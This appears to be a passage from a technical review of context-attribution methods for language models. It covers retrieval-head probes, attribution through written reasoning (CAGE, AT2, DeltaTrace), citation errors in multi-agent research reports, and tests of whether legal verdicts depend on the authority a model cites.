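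Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a probe on retrieval heads. It takes a weighted sum of how strongly each head writes the answer token. In three models, it separated answers taken from the passage from answers recalled from memory with an AUROC of at least 0.94. However, they trained it on passages with false answers, where the passage and memory lead to different words. If both give "Seattle", the retrieval heads may copy the name while other components recall it. The probe would then probably classify the answer as coming from the passage. It would have correctly detected copying, but this wouldn't show that the answer depended on the copying.

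A method by Yu and colleagues compares hidden states with and without the passage, but it predicts whether the passage was in the training data. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models. The passages in the training group came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the method may partly have detected the text's age. It performed at chance on another set of Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues note that a model may still take its answer from the supplied passage even if it saw that passage in training.

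Even an accurate probe might read something that the model doesn't use to choose between its sources. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a stronger test. Researchers write two prompts that present the same false statement, one with high authority and one with low authority. They then copy the internal value that the probe reads from one run to the other and check whether the choice of answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the value may predict the choice without contributing to it.

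### When both sources are enough

All these methods look for a single source, but an answer may have more than one. Earlier work found that knowledge from the context and from memory can pass through the model in parallel. Suppose retrieval heads raise the logit of "Seattle" by 4 relative to its nearest alternative, and components that recall facts raise it by 3. Either contribution alone is enough for the model to write "Seattle", so it makes no sense to ask which one produced the answer. We can still ask how much each added, although the result depends on how a method divides the credit.

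Two extra runs answer two narrower questions, whether the model would have said the same without the passage and whether it would have followed the passage if the passage had said something else. The table shows the four possible results when the true passage places the tower in Seattle. The last column shows how many of Qwen2.5-7B's claims in *Cited but Unused* fell into each group.

| Without the passage | With New York in the passage | Interpretation | Claims |
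|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | "Seattle" | The model knows the fact and keeps to it against the passage | 29 |
| "Seattle" | "New York" | Either source is enough, and the passage wins a conflict | 191 |
| Another answer | "New York" | The model needs the passage | 199 |
| Another answer | "Seattle" | The rest of the text may have helped the model remember | 6 |

For someone who runs a chatbot, the difference between the first two rows matters more than the origin of any one answer. In both rows, the chatbot can state the refund rule without reading the policy. If the airline changed the policy, the chatbot in the first row would probably keep giving the old rule while citing the new policy, whereas the one in the second row would probably give the new rule, so its knowledge of the old one does little harm. A removal score would be close to zero in both rows, so the only way to tell them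 apart is to change the policy text and ask again. The change should be one the airline might make, such as 60 days instead of 90, because a model may be right to doubt a stranger one.

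## Attributing long answers and answers reached in several steps

Copying a name is the easiest case for attribution, because the name stands at a definite place in the passage.

A summary has no such target, because one of its sentences may condense several sentences of an article. An answer that combines facts may not appear in the documents either. If a passage says that the Space Needle opened in 1962 and someone asks how old it was in 2022, the model has to work out the 60 years. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "2022 − 1962 = 60", the model can copy the 60 from its own text. The passage may still be the reason the model wrote 1962, but it then affects the answer indirectly, through the reasoning.

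### How one attention head copes

Basu and colleagues tried ATTNATTRIB, which reads a single attention head, on longer answers from Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 1,000 news articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 questions from NQ-Long, a set of Natural Questions items with answers several sentences long. They removed the sentences the method selected and measured the relative change in the answer's log-probability:

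change = |log *p*(answer | all) − log *p*(answer | without selection)| / |log *p*(answer | without selection)|

The change was consistently larger for ATTNATTRIB than for the other methods on both datasets. This is evidence that the text it identified contributed to the answer, but because the change is measured as an absolute value, a removal that made the answer *more* probable would also count as a success. The prompts also asked the models to answer with sentences taken from the text, so the experiment mostly tests attribution of long copied answers. A summary in the model's own words could be much harder to trace.

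In one printed example, the model was asked which two regions grow most of China's rice. It copied the top of a Wikipedia page, including the navigation menu, and ATTNATTRIB traced this answer to the page's opening. With that text removed, the model described rice growing along the Yangtze River and in the south. The attribution had correctly identified the text the model used, even though that text was a poor source for the question.

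Basu and colleagues tested the method on facts spread over several passages by scoring it against the evidence marked in HotpotQA, so these results measure whether the passages it identifies support the answer. A *hop* is a link from one fact to the next.

| Hops | F1, Vicuna-7B | F1, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

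Few questions have more than two hops, so the drop at five is uncertain. The drop from one hop to two is more reliable. It may occur because Basu and colleagues chose the head using passages that state the answer outright, so the head probably finds the passage containing the final name but misses the earlier passage that leads to it. They suggest choosing a head using multi-hop questions instead. Heads selected for non-literal retrieval might also do better.

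Attribution worked worst on yes-or-no questions. When the models answered only "Yes" or "No", the F1 score was 0.14, presumably because the passage contained no word to copy. It rose to 0.48 when the models also wrote the supporting facts. Asking for those facts is an easy improvement, but the attribution then mostly explains the added words, and the model may have answered "Yes" for some other reason.

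### Attributing an answer to the reasoning before it

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry call the search for influential parts of the reasoning *thought attribution*. Their method AT2, which weights attention heads, can be used for this unchanged because it can treat sentences of the reasoning as sources, along with sentences of the context.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tests AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. The test uses 400 questions from DROP, which require calculations from a passage, and 400 from Global Opinions QA, which ask for views on world issues and come without a passage. AT2 beat average attention and the gradient norm on the top-5 drop and the LDS, and did about as well as ContextCite with many removals. These results held even when AT2's coefficients were learned from a general set of reasoning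 problems. Both measures test contribution, but they give an advantage to methods trained on removals.

The text of the reasoning stays fixed in all these removals. If the reasoning already contains "2022 − 1962 = 60", masking the sentence about 1962 in the passage will hardly change the probability of "60 years". AT2 would then give the reasoning a high score and the passage a low one. These scores describe the last step correctly, but someone checking the answer against the document needs to know about the earlier step. Deleting the sentence and letting the model reason again would capture both steps, but would require a new and possibly long generation for every deletion.

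Attribution to the input can become much less accurate when a model reasons before answering. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several key items in a long text, with and without written reasoning, and used cases it answered correctly both ways. They scored the input tokens with AttnLRP and measured what share of the key tokens ranked in the top 10%. The share was 26% for direct answers and 9% for answers after reasoning, compared with 10% expected from a random ranking. Because they ranked only input tokens, the low share can't simply mean that the reasoning outscored the input. The ranking within the input was also no better than chance at picking out the key tokens.

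### Adding up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a remedy called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations):

1. For each token the model generated, score every earlier token, both in the prompt and in the model's own text. Any ordinary method will do, such as removal or integrated gradients.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide the rest by their total so that the scores leading into each generated token sum to one.
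3. Treat each score as the weight of an arrow from the earlier token to the later one. Together, the arrows form a graph.
4. Choose the part of the answer to explain. Multiply the weights along each path from a prompt token to that part, and add up the paths.

If *w*(*p*, *t*) is the direct weight from prompt token *p* to generated token *t*, the total influence is:

total(*p*, *t*) = *w*(*p*, *t*) + Σ *w*(*s*, *t*) × total(*p*, *s*)

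The sum runs over every token *s* that the model generated before *t*. If the matrix *A* holds the direct weights, the same calculation is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, where *A*² covers paths of two arrows and *A*³ covers paths of three. In their experiments, Walker and Ewetz grouped the tokens into sentences to save computation.

Suppose the passage about the Space Needle has two sentences, "The tower opened in 1962" and "Its restaurant seats 60 people". The model writes the subtraction and then answers "60 years". Leaving the question aside, three nodes can influence the answer, with these invented weights:

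| From | To the reasoning | To the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Restaurant | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning | – | 0.85 |

Direct attribution uses only the arrows from the passage to the answer. It ranks the restaurant sentence first, perhaps because that sentence contains the number 60. Adding the paths through the reasoning raises the opening date's score to 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.815 and the restaurant's to 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.185, so the opening date, which is the true source, now ranks first.

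The two totals add up to one, as they always do in CAGE. This is a serious limit for anyone worried about parametric memory, because the method would still divide the whole answer among the prompt's tokens if the model had recalled 1962 from training. Setting negative scores to zero also hides text that counted against the answer. And because CAGE groups tokens by sentence, if one sentence of the reasoning contains two facts and the answer uses only one, the sources of both get credit.

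CAGE works on top of another method, so Walker and Ewetz compared five methods with and without it, on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the deletion tests, they replaced prompt sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. This measure, called RISE, is smaller when the probability falls sooner. They also used a variant, MAS, that takes the size of the scores into account.

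CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the set of tests. Individual gains varied widely. RISE fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for the method that removes sentences, tested on MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, but only from 0.185 to 0.184 for another method on a simpler task of listing facts.

The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, on maths problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." The score is the fraction of the original sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved it in 17 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain was 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458, which still left more than half the sentences outside that range. The score is based on the assumption that every original sentence mattered equally, regardless of how the model used it, so this is closer to a test of support. The deletion results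 are better evidence about contribution. Neither set of tests included ContextCite or AT2.

### Faster and simpler ways to trace back

Scoring every generated sentence takes a lot of computation when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, scores a whole span at once. It first attributes the answer, then attributes the high-scoring reasoning tokens as a group, weighted by their scores. Even one such extra step improved the results, and the method ran more than 130 times faster than existing methods.

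*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in another way, by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It masks all the source tokens, measures how far the log-probability of the full response falls, and divides that difference among the tokens. A token that made the response less likely gets a negative score. The table shows RISE scores for Qwen3-8B (lower is better).

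| Method | HotpotQA | MoreHopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.286 | 0.368 |
| Removal | 0.133 | 0.249 | 0.380 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.349 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.232 |

The test scored the full response, which is what DeltaTrace is designed to explain, and it included only 48 examples from HotpotQA. FlashTrace did better on some tasks that require several items at once. Explaining the whole response can also give a high score to a passage that the reasoning discusses for a paragraph and then dismisses, even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

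Conversations in which a model calls tools over many turns raise the same difficulty. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each of the model's turns back through the turns before it. Ordinary attribution assigned a score to fewer than 20% of the true source turns two steps back from the answer, while tracing step by step assigned one to more than 50%. Tracing step by step also raised recall of the sources from 39.8% to 76.5% on one dataset when a plain similarity search did the scoring. Much of the benefit evidently comes from going back one step at a time, whichever scoring method is used. However, a chain of similarity searches does not test whether a turn contributed to the answer.

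In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) look only at links within the reasoning, estimating how much each step changes the probability of later ones. Their method needs no access to the model's internals, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Citation errors in reports by several agents

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. They divide the work among *agents*, each a language model with its own task. Typically, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The agents may rewrite a fact three or four times, and its citation can get lost or attached to a different claim.

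Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a way to find where this happens. They take a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and compare it with everything the orchestrator had received. The comparison can reveal four kinds of error:

- *Hallucination*: nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports it, but only through text that had no citation.
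- *Uncited output*: the input had citations, and the agent dropped them all.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

If the orchestrator passes, Hirsch and colleagues apply the same test to the agent that wrote the supporting text, and so on back to the web pages. They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks each.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
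|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agents, but it still looks like the weak point when errors in the report are traced back. One reason is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. The tracing rule probably contributes too. It starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first fault, so when a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

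On a larger set of 50 tasks, AI-Q's citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when its orchestrator received snippets from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be considerably smaller.

The method tests only for support, by having a language model judge whether one text implies another. The model's judgments matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. A developer can therefore use the method to find where a claim lost its support, but not to find which text led an agent to write the claim.

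### Swapping the law behind a verdict

Legal reasoning normally names the article, precedent or clause that decides the case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked whether models' verdicts depend on the authority they name. To test for contribution, they kept the facts of each case fixed, replaced the authority with another, and checked whether the verdict changed. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, typically using 30 cases for each model in each comparison.

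In one comparison, models judged whether the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases violated Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. In another dataset, they answered questions about the subject area of US Supreme Court opinions. Across these two datasets, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the model and the comparison. For obligations in non-disclosure agreements, it changed in 43.3% to 50.0%. When required to name the authority, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, so a correct name is weak evidence that the verdict depends on that authority.

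The rates of change are hard to interpret. Some changes are noise, since rewording alone changed the verdict on the Article 8 question in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases. An unchanged verdict can also be right, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the correct verdict differs between the two versions. For the non-disclosure agreements, there were 12 such cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. A model that was always right would change its verdict every time, but these models were right only 57.7% to 76.7% of the time on this task. If a model made independent mistakes at those rates in both versions of a case, its verdict would change in about 51% to 64% of cases. Ordinary errors could thus explain nearly all of the shortfall, even if the models did not ignore the clause.

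The remaining dataset, CaseHOLD, comes closest to context attribution because the precedent is part of the supplied text. The model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and chooses which of five statements of a legal ruling belongs in it. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe". The models changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases, and at least one never did. The name evidently contributed little, but the researchers acknowledge that the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the ruling. Replacing both the name and the sentences that describe the precedent would show whether the model relied on the precedent at all.
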